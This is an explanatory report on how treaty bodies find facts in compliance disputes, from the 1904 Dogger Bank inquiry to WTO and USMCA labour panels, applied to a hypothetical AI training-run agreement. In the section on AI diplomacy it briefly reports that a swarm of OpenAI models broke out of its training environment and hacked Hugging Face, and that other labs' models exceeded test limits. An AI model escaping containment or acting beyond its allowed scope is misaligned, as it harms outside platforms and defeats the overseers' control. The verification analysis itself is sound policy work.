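# Fact-finding and verification bodies for disputes over compliance with international agreements, and their use for AI

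## What fact-finding bodies do, and what an AI agreement would ask of them

A fact-finding body establishes what happened when one state accuses another of breaking an international agreement. A disagreement between parties over whether one of them has kept an agreement is called a compliance dispute. In some of these disputes, both sides accept the events and argue about what the text requires. In others, they disagree about what happened, and someone has to establish the facts before the legal question matters much. Trade panels, arbitral tribunals, treaty inspectorates and commissions of inquiry all do this work, with very different powers. None of them does it yet for artificial intelligence, although researchers have proposed bodies that would.

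### The Dogger Bank inquiry

The international commission of inquiry was first used in a dispute almost entirely about facts. At about one in the morning on 22 October 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, warships of the Russian Baltic fleet opened fire near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, where about thirty steam trawlers from Hull were fishing. In ten to twelve minutes they killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one boat and damaged five more. The fleet was sailing to the Far East, and according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, its admiral had heard rumours of Japanese torpedo boats in the area.

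Britain and Russia disagreed about whether any torpedo boats had been present, not about whether a navy may shell fishermen at will. The United Press Association's *North Sea Commission* reported from Paris in January 1905 that both governments had submitted statements of fact and stood by their accounts. Russia said its ships had fired on two torpedo boats, had noticed the trawlers and signalled to protect them, and had then had to keep firing to protect the battleships.

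France had suggested a commission of inquiry under the *1899 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, which allowed states to set one up when they disagreed about facts. The convention limited such a commission to stating the facts and left both states free to decide how to respond. Britain and Russia agreed on the details in the *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia*, signed on 25 November 1904. Britain, Russia, France and the United States would each supply a senior naval officer. Those four would choose a fifth, or the Emperor of Austria would if they could not agree. The fifth was an Austrian admiral. The five would decide by majority. Britain and Russia also each appointed a legal assessor to advise the commissioners and an agent to take part on its behalf.

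The commission's main weakness was access to evidence. Both governments promised it every facility it needed, but only "to the utmost extent which they may find possible", so each decided for itself what it could hand over. When a party refuses to supply evidence it holds, many later tribunals can draw a conclusion against it, called an adverse inference. The declaration did not expressly give the admirals any such power.

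The commissioners reported on 26 February 1905, three months after the signing. *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (Choate, 1905) contains their text. All five agreed that the trawlers had committed no hostile act. A majority found that there had been no torpedo boats among the trawlers or nearby, and that opening fire was "not justifiable". The Russian commissioner dissented. Two pieces of evidence look especially telling. Another Russian division had met the same fishing fleet earlier that night, put a searchlight on the nearest boats, seen that they were harmless and sailed on. Several Russian shells had also hit the Russian cruiser *Aurora*, which led the commissioners to suppose that the squadron might have mistaken one of its own ships for the enemy.

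The commissioners also wrote that they did not know what the ships had been firing at or why the fire to port had gone on so long. The declaration contained no standard of proof (how sure a body must be before it states a fact as found) and no burden of proof (the rule that settles which party loses if a fact stays unproven). A commission that only reports can work without these rules, but a tribunal needs them because it has to rule for one side or the other.

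Russia accepted the report and paid about $300,000, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The inquiry was probably less decisive than this suggests. The Press Association's *North Sea Commission* records that the Russian agents had already offered to compensate the victims in their closing submissions, before the commissioners reported. Blame was still unresolved, and the commissioners were gentle about it, declaring at the end of their report that nothing in their findings discredited the Russian admiral's military qualities or his humanity. Both governments also wanted to avoid a war. The case is good evidence that a commission can help two states that want a way out of a dispute, but much weaker evidence that it can help when one state wants to hide what happened.

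States have rarely used this form of inquiry again. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry*, a page in a case-law database, lists four reports, dated 1905, 1918, 1922 and 1962, all about incidents at sea.

### Monitoring, verification, fact-finding and adjudication

These four activities often go by each other's names, and a treaty that mixes them up can leave a body with the powers for one job and the duty to do another. Take a data centre that a state has promised to declare. Monitoring is the routine collection of information about it: satellite pictures, electricity readings, a yearly form. Nobody has accused anybody of anything. Verification compares that information with what the state declared or promised, and ends in a judgement that the two match or do not. (In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short science brief, the word has a wider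 sense: the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another.)

Fact-finding in a dispute begins with an accusation about a particular event, for example that a building housed a secret training run in March. The accused state responds, the evidence conflicts, and the fact-finders have to determine and record what happened. An adjudicator applies the agreement to those facts and decides, usually with binding force, whether the state broke it.

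An odd reading from a power meter does not show a breach, because the meter may be broken. A body can also find that a state ran 50,000 chips for two months but have no authority to call that a violation. In practice institutions combine these jobs, as the admirals did in 1905. Their convention limited them to facts, but under the declaration they also had to decide who was responsible and how much blame each party bore, which is close to a verdict.

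### The main kinds of body

The usual body in trade disputes is a panel, a small group appointed for one case to find the facts and apply the agreement to them. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a panel that lacks expertise on a technical question can ask an expert review group for a written advisory report.

An arbitral tribunal does much the same work, but the parties have more say over who sits on it and what question it decides, and they accept in advance that its award will bind them. Some treaties instead send narrow technical questions to a single neutral expert. Under the Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan, for example, an engineer decides certain disagreements about dam design.

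A commission of inquiry on the Dogger Bank model establishes facts and leaves the consequences to the states.

An inspectorate is a standing technical staff that monitors and inspects under a treaty, whether or not there is a dispute. The best-known examples belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Because inspectors enter sites with military and commercial secrets, they sometimes work under managed access, which means agreed limits that let them check one point without exposing other secrets. They report to a political organ, the body of member states that decides what to do with a finding. At the IAEA this is the Board of Governors, and at the OPCW it is the Executive Council. States with allies and interests therefore vote on the findings, rather than the people who know what the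 inspectors saw.

### Compute, training runs, inference and evaluations

The AI models that worry governments are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run repeatedly adjusts those parameters, using data, to improve the outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model. The same chips can do both, so an inspector who sees a hall full of busy chips cannot tell from that alone whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

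Compute is the computing work that AI chips do, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The total is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, their running time, and their utilization, which is the share of peak speed they actually achieve. A leading chip of 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations a second at peak speed. At 40% utilization, 30,000 of them would take a little over three months to reach 10^26 operations.

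Treaty designers are drawn to compute because it is physical. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but large-scale training takes big buildings and a lot of chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. The Board's scientists think outsiders could check, now or soon, how much compute a developer has, how it divides that compute between training and inference, where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed agreed safety-testing procedures. They do not think anyone can yet reliably verify a model's inner workings.

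An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might give the model a hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or put it in a simulated office and watch whether it breaks the rules. The score depends on the conditions, including the tools the model has and how long it may work, so it means little unless those conditions are known.

Much of the hope for checking such things without exposing secrets rests on attestation, in which hardware or software produces a cryptographically signed record of what it ran. It is very uncertain how soon states could rely on it to check each other. Expert estimates reported by the UN Scientific Advisory Board for verification built into AI hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

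### AI diplomacy in December 2026

No binding international agreement provides for verification of AI compute, training runs or evaluations. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in 2024, requires parties to report on their own measures but does not provide for data centre inspections. The United States and China, whose companies make the most powerful models, are in talks, have a plan for a warning channel and have made some general statements.

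On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an AI dialogue after meeting Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. He said Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Several AI incidents had already occurred by then. In July, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, a swarm of OpenAI models had broken out of its training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models, and models from other American and Chinese companies had also gone beyond the limits of their tests.

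Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote the Tsinghua University researcher Sun Chenghao, who expects named contacts and an agreed way of classifying incidents to help the two sides clarify facts early in a crisis. That would be useful. But a channel of this sort carries one government's account to the other and gives neither any means of checking it, and the record of earlier hotlines is patchy. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not get through to their counterparts. By mid-November the AI channel was still not in operation, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

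On 20 November, back from a summit with Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that the two would "do some joint guardrails". Neither government had announced what the guardrails would contain or when negotiators would start on them (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026). Bessent said the same day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. A week later, neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Inspection looks even further off, since Trump told reporters in September that the United States was ahead and that "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

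The other document of the autumn, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is domestic. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed it on 29 September. Its four layers are controls inside the company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or single method of testing. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written for Homeland Security News Wire by a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government, compares the accord with those agreements, which by law had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says only that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and a panel could not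 find a company in breach of that wording.

The companies' follow-up commitments are a little firmer, because outsiders could at least check whether they meet the deadlines. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet, quotes a White House statement that the companies promised on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that China's binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but don't give independent evaluators a continuing presence inside a laboratory while it trains a model.

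### An illustrative agreement

Since there is no real treaty to work from, a simple hypothetical one has to serve. In this illustrative agreement each state takes on three duties:

- (a) to declare AI data centres above a stated size;
- (b) to declare any training run above 10^26 operations before it starts;
- (c) to run agreed evaluations on the resulting model and report the results truthfully.

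The second duty resembles an idea in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, under which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would check for that notice before granting access. The compute threshold is crude, since a capable model may need less compute, but it is a specific number, so two states can disagree about whether someone crossed it.

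Suppose one state accuses the other of breaking the agreement. Under (a), the dispute might be about a large building with a heavy power supply that the accused state describes as ordinary cloud computing, and the body would need to learn what is inside. Under (b), it would need to establish the total number of operations and the date the work began. It would soon also have to consider whether three jobs of 4 × 10^25 operations, each starting from the parameters the last one produced, count as three runs or one, which is partly a legal question. Under (c), it would have to establish that the model tested was the model trained, that the testers used the agreed conditions, and that the reported score was the one they got.

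In 1904 the Russian government controlled the ships, the crews and the logbooks. Under an AI agreement, states would owe the duties but private companies would hold most of the evidence, so a government might deny a training run in good faith and be wrong. That may not matter for (a) and (b), because the run went undeclared whether or not the government knew about it. The word "truthfully" makes (c) harder to apply. The drafters would have to decide whether a state breaches it by reporting, in good faith, a false score from a company that misled it.

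## Starting an inquiry and setting its deadlines

A state that suspects a breach needs a way to start an inquiry while the evidence still exists. Treaties differ widely on who may start one, how much the accuser must show first, and who can stop it. Most also set deadlines, but in the best-documented recent cases the panels missed them by months or years.

### Who can start a case, and who can stop it

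At the WTO, any member government can start a case, and in practice nobody can stop it. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, the complaining state first asks for consultations. If these fail to settle the dispute within 60 days (20 in urgent cases), it can request a panel from the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits. The accused state can block the request at one meeting, but at the next the Body establishes the panel unless every member present, including the complainant, agrees not to. The request has to identify the measures at issue and summarise the legal basis, but it does not have to prove anything. This works well for trade, because a tariff or an import ban is usually a published law, but a secret AI training run would be harder for a complainant to identify.

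The USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020, does not even require a meeting to set up an ordinary panel. The panel exists as soon as the complaining state delivers its request, according to *Chapter 31 Disputes* from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR).

Arms control treaties let foreigners into secret sites, so their drafters argued much harder about how an inspection could be stopped. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes this surprisingly difficult. Any party can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to any site on another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse it. The request must name the site, describe the suspected breach and include the information behind the suspicion. Under Article IX, the OPCW's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can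 do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, puts the burden on members who want an inspection. Its Executive Council would have 96 hours to vote on an on-site inspection, which would need 30 of 51 votes to go ahead. So 22 members could block it by voting no, abstaining or staying away. Under the chemical weapons rule, an inspection goes ahead if 11 members decline to vote against it. A government whose trading partners are afraid to offend it would much prefer the test-ban rule, because their abstentions would count against an inspection.

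The test-ban treaty is also stricter about evidence. A request must rest on data from the treaty's worldwide network of sensors, on technical intelligence that a state lawfully collected, or on both. A tip from a human source is not enough. This would be a bad rule to copy for AI, since the person most likely to reveal a secret training run is someone who works on it.

Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the inspectorate can itself start an inquiry by seeking a special inspection when it considers the information a state has given it inadequate for its job. It must then consult the state and get its agreement to visit extra locations, though the Board of Governors can declare the matter "essential and urgent" and call on the state to comply. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, asked for access to two North Korean sites that his staff suspected of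 holding nuclear waste. The Board backed his request on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the inspectors did not get into either site.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made such a complaint in October 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and asked the Council to set up a commission to investigate. On 2 November the proposal received two votes in favour and ten abstentions, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it. It needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without the vetoes. The same procedure would be nearly useless in an AI agreement, because the two countries with the most powerful models both have a veto.

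The chemical weapons rule may not be the one to copy, because no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997. After the chemical attacks in Syria, the OPCW's director-general instead set up a fact-finding mission in 2014 with Syria's consent. Governments plausibly hold back for several reasons that a voting rule does not address. The accuser has to reveal some of what its intelligence services know. It looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, which can happen because the accusation was wrong or because the other side cleaned up in time. It can also expect a request against one of its own sites soon afterwards.

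### Deadlines on paper and time taken

The limits below run from different starting points, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Procedure | Limit in the treaty | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| WTO panel | 6 months from the panel's composition to its report to the parties (3 if urgent); at most 9 from its establishment to circulation to all members | From establishment to circulation: 22 months (Hong Kong's complaint about US origin marks); 48 months (China's complaint about US steel and aluminium tariffs) |
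| Ordinary USMCA panel | 150 days from the last panelist's appointment to the initial report, then 30 to the final report | About 16 months from the request (Mexican corn) |
| USMCA rapid labour panel | About 72 days from the request to the determination | 248 days (San Martín); 428 days (Camino Rojo) |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 12 hours for the Council to stop it; access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country; 84 hours on site; final report 30 days after the inspection | No known request |
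| Test-ban on-site inspection | 96 hours for the vote; team in the country within 6 days of the request; 60 days on site, extendable by 70 | Treaty not in force |
| IAEA special inspection | No fixed limit | North Korea refused in 1993 |
| Biological weapons complaint | No fixed limit | Security Council rejected an investigation in 2022 |

Under WTO rules, a panel should "in no case" take longer than nine months, but the rules are much less firm about what happens if it does. A panel that expects to miss the six-month limit only has to write to the members with its reasons and a new estimate. The delays in the two cases in the table were probably longer than usual, because both cases involved American arguments about national security, which panels had rarely had to handle. But a government accused of a secret training run would almost certainly make the same kind of argument.

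An ordinary USMCA panel has a deadline of 150 days, which it may extend, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcing International Trade Obligations in USMCA* (2020). The 150 days start when the last panelist takes office, so delays in appointing panelists do not reduce the panel's allotted time.

Arms control deadlines are set in hours and days because their drafters expected cheating states to move things before inspectors arrived. Such short deadlines look far better suited to AI, but nobody knows whether they would be met. The panels that did meet had weeks or months and still missed their deadlines, and the Camino Rojo file shows in detail how that happens.

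### The Camino Rojo mine

Camino Rojo is a gold and silver mine in the Mexican state of Zacatecas, owned by the Canadian company Orla Mining. In 2024 two unions were competing to represent its workers. Los Mineros, which held the collective agreement, accused the company of helping the rival union, Beneficio de Minas.

The USMCA's Rapid Response Labor Mechanism is a special procedure that applies only between the United States and Mexico. Under the text published by Global Affairs Canada, a panel may determine only whether workers at a particular site are being denied the right to organise and bargain collectively. *Anticipating the First USMCA RRM Panel Determination* (2024), on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, points out that a panel does not decide whether Mexico broke the agreement. The mechanism is unusually relevant to AI because the dispute is between two governments,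 but the facts are about what a private company did on its own premises, and the company has most of the evidence.

A union can ask a government to take up its case, but the government decides whether to do so, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *USMCA Labor Enforcement Myth v Fact* (2019). Los Mineros petitioned the US government on 24 June 2024. On 29 August the United States asked Mexico to investigate, a step required before the United States could request a panel. To make the request, it needed only a good-faith basis for its complaint and enough information for Mexico to investigate. From that day it could delay the final settlement of customs accounts for the mine's goods, so the mechanism put some financial pressure on the company before anyone had made a finding.

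Mexico had ten days to say whether it would investigate and 45 days to report, and it met both deadlines. On 11 October it reported signs of employer interference but no evidence for the other allegations. The two governments could not agree on a remedy, and on 12 December the United States requested a panel.

The workers held the vote at the centre of the dispute before any panelist had a file to read. On 22 November 2024 they chose Beneficio de Minas by 91 votes to 52, and a Mexican labour court confirmed the result six days later.

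From the request onwards, the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Panel's *Panel's Final Determination* (2026) gives a date for nearly every step:

| Step | Treaty limit | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of three panelists by lot | 3 business days | 8 days, to 20 December 2024 |
| Check of the petition | 5 business days | 21 days, to 10 January 2025 |
| Mexico's answer to the request for verification | 7 business days | 10 days, to 20 January (within the limit) |
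| Verification | 30 days after Mexico receives the request | 340 days from the request, to 16–17 December 2025 |
| Determination | 30 days after the verification | 58 days, to 13 February 2026 |

If everyone had used all the time the treaty allows, the panel would have finished around 22 February 2025. It took about six times as long as it should have and finished almost a year after that date.

The opening check took longer than it should have, even allowing for Christmas, but it delayed the case by a couple of weeks at most. The panel only had to confirm that the petition identified a site covered by the mechanism, named the relevant Mexican laws and stated a basis for the accusation. In the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Panel's *Confirmación de la petición conforme al artículo 31-A.6 del T-MEC* (2025), the panelists found that the petition met these requirements on its face and said they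 were not judging either side's arguments.

Mexico agreed to the verification in time, but it could have refused. The United States could then have asked the panel to decide without a verification, and the panel would have taken the refusal into account.

Written submissions and scheduling then took about eight months. The Mexican panelist resigned on 3 February 2025, which stopped the proceedings until a replacement took over on 13 February. This is the only suspension in the record. Mexico filed its first written argument on 14 February, and the United States replied on 25 April. The panel waited until 23 June to invite the company and the two unions to comment. Their answers came in over the next few weeks, though the determination gives one of them a date that does not exist, 31 June. Both governments filed rebuttals on 4 September. On 12 September the panel asked the company whether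 it exported gold to the United States, which mattered because the mechanism covers only certain sites. The company answered within a week, and it is hard to see why the panel could not have asked in January. On 10 October the panel and the governments agreed on dates for the verification, which were more than two months away.

The panelists do not explain any of these gaps. I read the dates to mean that the treaty puts the verification near the start, within 30 days, and that the panel moved it to the end, after a full exchange of written arguments. As a result, a rapid inquiry became ordinary trade litigation with a short fact-finding stage just before the hearing.

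The record mentions no visit to the mine, although the word "verification" suggests one. The panelists spent two days in Monterrey, a city in another state, questioning managers, members of both unions, a lawyer for the parent company and an official from Mexico's labour ministry. They played audio recordings to the witnesses and showed them documents. Some witnesses from Beneficio de Minas at first said they recognised a voice on the recordings, but withdrew this after hearing more of them.

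The most important document was a chain of emails from August 2024 with "union leave" in the subject line. In it, a manager asked colleagues to let a worker carry out union activities, but the general manager told the panel in December 2025 that the company gave no worker such help. Someone involved in the exchange had left the company by the time of the verification, but others who had received the emails confirmed that they were real. The panel called them "irrefutable proof" that the company had intervened.

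Those emails came from a screenshot that Los Mineros had given the Mexican labour ministry during the ministry's own investigation in autumn 2024, some 14 months before the verification. If nobody had saved it, the panel would have had much weaker evidence, mainly recordings that witnesses disputed and testimony from people on opposing sides.

The panel found that the company had favoured Beneficio de Minas and had gone along with threats against its opponents. It rejected the claim of an assault on a union leader because it had no medical, police or court records of one. The two governments published the result on 26 March 2026, according to USTR's *USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Panel Finds "Severe" Denial of Rights* (2026). The panel recommended remedies including a public apology and compensation. It could not tell how far the interference had changed the vote, and said that only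 the Mexican courts could overturn the vote. Los Mineros had a finding in its favour after 428 days, but it still did not have the collective agreement.

### The San Martín mine

The mechanism's first panel had been similarly slow. The United States requested it on 22 August 2023, over the San Martín mine, also in Zacatecas. According to USTR's *USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Panel Releases Determination Regarding Grupo Mexico Mine* (2024), the panel held its verification on 26 and 27 February 2024 and a hearing on the next two days. It issued its determination on 26 April, 248 days after the request and 59 days after the verification, instead of within 30.

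Here too, the governments exchanged written arguments through the autumn before anyone checked the facts, and the verification again consisted at least partly of interviews. The *Closing Statement of the United States of America* (2024) mentions that the panel had questioned multiple witnesses. The panelists understood that they had broad powers to seek out information. According to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, the company's lawyers complained that the panel had not let them attend when it spoke to their client. They had a point about fairness, but a worker who may have to criticise the company is likely to speak more freely without its lawyers in the room.

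According to Mexico's account, the panel decided that the conduct fell outside its powers because of when it happened and which Mexican laws applied. The process took eight months and did not establish what the company had done. The case had passed the opening check because that check covers only whether a petition contains the right elements. This lets cases start quickly, but a panel can then spend months on a case it has no authority to decide. An AI body could avoid some of this by settling its jurisdiction in the first few weeks while its technical staff collect evidence.

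### A three-month training run

The 30,000 chips in the earlier example need about 96 days to reach 10^26 operations. With 100,000 chips of the same kind, the run takes 29 days.

Even if the rival government became suspicious on the first day, WTO rules would have it spend 60 days in consultations, wait for two meetings and then allow up to 30 days for the choice of panelists. The 96-day run would be over, or nearly so, before the panel first met. The urgent procedure is 40 days shorter but still too slow for the 29-day run. Under the rapid labour mechanism, Mexico has 45 days to investigate itself. With the panel's own time limits added, the latest date for the verification is around day 87, or ten days later if the two sides have to consult on a remedy. At the speed of the Camino Rojo case, counting from the American request for an investigation, the verification would begin on day 474,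 by which time a developer could have finished four 96-day runs and be well into a fifth.

Only the arms control timetables are fast enough. Chemical weapons inspectors could be inside the site about five days after the accused state learned of the request. In countries that have accepted its Additional Protocol, the IAEA can visit certain locations on 24 hours' notice, but these visits are part of routine monitoring and don't require one state to accuse another.

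An inquiry that starts late can still establish some breaches. In the illustrative agreement, a state has to declare a large training run before it starts, so an undeclared run is a breach from its first day and remains one after the chips are put to other uses. A body with good records could establish the breach a year later, but it could not stop the run or undo it, since a finished model is easy to copy. In that respect, a late finding would leave the accuser in about the same position as Los Mineros.

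Preserving records is therefore more urgent than setting up the panel. Useful records include logs of which jobs ran on which chips, electricity and network data, and checkpoints (copies of a partly trained model that developers save during training). Companies routinely delete these records for innocent reasons, mostly to save space. Under the labour mechanism, the United States could put a hold on customs accounts from the day of its first request, but the procedure has no equivalent hold on documents, a gap that an AI agreement should avoid.

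International courts can order a state to preserve evidence, but even this is slow if the court must first make a decision. The Gambia took Myanmar to the International Court of Justice on 11 November 2019, accusing it of genocide against the Rohingya, and asked for emergency measures. The court ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence 73 days later, on 23 January 2020. That is quick for an international court, but a similar delay under an AI agreement would give a company time to wipe its logs.

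The duty to preserve evidence should start automatically, without a vote or a panel, when a state files a complaint that names a site and a period. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for physical evidence. No later than 12 hours after inspectors arrive in the country, the accused state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, even though the inspectors may not get inside for days. An AI version would cover chips leaving the building as well as data.

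A complaint usually arrives late, when routine deletion may already have removed the relevant records, so the agreement would also need to require developers to keep certain records for a year or two, whether or not anyone has accused them. A government that is hiding a training run will not reliably keep its logs, but destroying them would then be a breach in itself, and a gap in the records of a known data centre may be easier to prove than the run itself.

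### Fishing expeditions and espionage

Rivals could abuse a fast trigger. A government might accuse a competitor without any real suspicion, hoping that inspectors find something, or simply to get people into the building. This risk is more serious for AI than for labour rights or even chemical weapons, because the parameters of a frontier model fit on a few storage devices and a thief who copies them has the model. Lesser secrets, such as the layout of a cluster or the size of a training run, would also be valuable to a competitor. Trump's remark in September that he was not looking to "open it up" suggests that Washington would resist a rule under which China could send inspectors to an American laboratory unless a large majority of some council objected within 12 hours.

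Existing treaties rely partly on punishment to deter abusive complaints. If a USMCA panel finds that a government has used the labour mechanism in bad faith and the two sides cannot settle the matter, the injured government can bar the other from the mechanism for two years. The test-ban treaty would let its Executive Council charge the accuser for the preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and to sit on the Council. The chemical weapons council can consider making an abusive accuser pay. These penalties might discourage nuisance complaints, but they would not discourage a state that expected to obtain a frontier model, because the model would be worth far more to it than the right to complain for two years.

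Requiring more proof at the start would keep out more bad requests, but also good ones. Before an inspection, the accuser may have only satellite pictures of a building, a rise in electricity use and a source it cannot name. An accuser that could already prove the training run would have little need for inspectors. The WTO and the labour mechanism are right to ask for a clear accusation at this stage and leave proof for later.

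A better answer is to limit what an easy trigger can set in motion. A request to preserve evidence gives the accuser no information, so it can take effect automatically, with a limit on how many requests a state may have open at once. Preservation carries some risk, because every extra checkpoint a company keeps is another copy of the model that someone could steal. The company could reduce this risk by storing the files itself and giving the body only a cryptographic hash of each one, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The hash would show that a file had not changed since the complaint, but not that it was genuine to begin with.

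Inspectors need a second decision before they can enter the site. The voting rules described above assume a council of dozens of states, but the first AI agreement may have only two parties, so the accused would have half the votes. A small standing group of neutral screeners would work better. They could take a few days to check that the complaint is specific, falls within the agreement and is based on more than a guess. The inspection would go ahead unless they all agreed to stop it. The accuser could also show them a sensitive source in confidence, which it would not do in front of the whole membership.

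This gives screeners a lot of power to act on thin evidence. They will sometimes accept a baseless request, and the harm from that depends mainly on how much inspectors can see once inside. If they can see almost everything, no government with a leading AI company is likely to agree to let inspections start quickly, however carefully the drafters design the screening.

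## Choosing the members: lawyers, engineers and scientists

To decide whether a complaint about a secret training run is more than a guess, a screener needs to know something about training runs, and so does anyone who later hears the case. The same people also have to interpret the treaty, be fair to both governments and write a decision that the loser will find hard to attack. Few people can do all of this, so most treaties bring in both lawyers and technical specialists, but treaties differ widely in how they divide the work.

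| Body | Who frames the technical question | Who answers it | Who decides if the experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO panel | The panel | Outside scientists | The panel |
| Indus Court of Arbitration | The two governments and the court | The court, which has at least one engineer | The court, by majority |
| Indus neutral expert | The two governments, then the expert | One engineer, with assistants | The same engineer |
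| Special arbitration (Law of the Sea) | The two governments | Five arbitrators, preferably from lists of specialists | The same five, by majority |
| Espoo inquiry commission | The treaty, which fixes the question | Three scientific or technical experts | The same three, by majority |
| Law of the Sea tribunal with non-voting experts | The judges or arbitrators | Experts who sit beside them | The judges or arbitrators |
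| Kyoto Compliance Committee | A technical review team | The review team, with a reply from the state | Ten members with legal experience |

### Generalists who consult scientists

A WTO panel normally has three members, most of them trade diplomats or trade lawyers. They may know nothing about the science in a dispute, such as apple diseases or growth hormones, so the rules let them consult individual scientists or set up an expert review group.

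Under the WTO's rules for these groups, the panel decides what the group will look at. Officials of the governments in dispute cannot serve, and citizens of either side can serve only if both sides agree or if the panel cannot find the expertise elsewhere. The group shows both sides a draft and considers their comments before it gives the panel a final report. As of August 2022, no panel had set up such a group.

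Panels have preferred to put written questions to individual scientists. One panel's reasons appear in a 2008 report by the WTO Appellate Body, which used to hear appeals from panels. The scientists came from different fields, so it made sense to ask each about their own. The panel also did not want a consensus text that would hide minority views. That is a good reason, because a panel of generalists that receives a single agreed report may never learn that one of five toxicologists thought the others were wrong. The European side in that case complained that separate answers had been "disastrous", since the experts contradicted each other on crucial points. But if the experts really disagree, the panel should know, even if its members are poorly equipped to choose between them.

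The panel writes the questions for its experts, and it can make mistakes in doing so. In a case about Japanese testing rules for imported fruit, a panel based its ruling against Japan on a less restrictive test that its experts had suggested. The Appellate Body overturned that finding because the complainant, the United States, had never proposed such a test. In a case about Australian restrictions on New Zealand apples, a panel asked its experts whether a milder rule would achieve Australia's chosen level of protection. The Appellate Body had reservations about this. Experts can estimate a risk, but the panel itself has to decide whether the risk is low enough to satisfy the agreement, because that is a legal question.

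In the earlier example of three linked training jobs, an engineer could say whether each job continued from the previous one, but the panel would have to decide how many training runs they count as.

### Engineers on the bench

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides a river system between India and Pakistan, provides for a Court of Arbitration with seven members. Each government appoints two, and the other three, called umpires, are a chairman, an engineer and an international lawyer, according to SCC Online's *Indus Waters Treaty*. If the governments cannot agree on the umpires, outsiders named in the treaty can choose them. These include the heads of MIT and Imperial College London, who can choose the engineer.

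In practice lawyers have dominated. The Court of Arbitration's *Partial Award* in the first case, about India's Kishenganga dam, lists six judges and lawyers and one member with an engineering title, the hydrologist Howard Wheater. The Court of Arbitration's *Award on Issues of General Interpretation of the Indus Waters Treaty* (2025) shows that the court now hearing a second case has only five members, including a hydrologist and a former river basin manager. India refused to appoint its two members. It also raised six objections to the case, according to Pratap (2026), and took no part in it. The court went ahead with Pakistan's two appointees. Proceeding without a state's appointees stops that state from blocking a case by staying away, but also makes the result easier for it to dismiss.

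The neutral expert, an engineer working alone, decides narrower questions of more than twenty listed types. His decision is final and cannot be appealed to the Court of Arbitration.

The current neutral expert, Michel Lino, decided this year that he needed help with computer models of sediment and water flow at two Indian dams. Under the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Terms of Reference for Modelling Specialists* (2026), four specialists run the models on his instructions, but he alone decides what the results mean for the dispute. Pakistan had suggested that the specialists also help evaluate the results, but he refused. Both governments receive his instructions, the models and the underlying data, and can question the specialists at a meeting. The specialists had to declare that they were independent of both countries, and may never work on any other project about the two dams.

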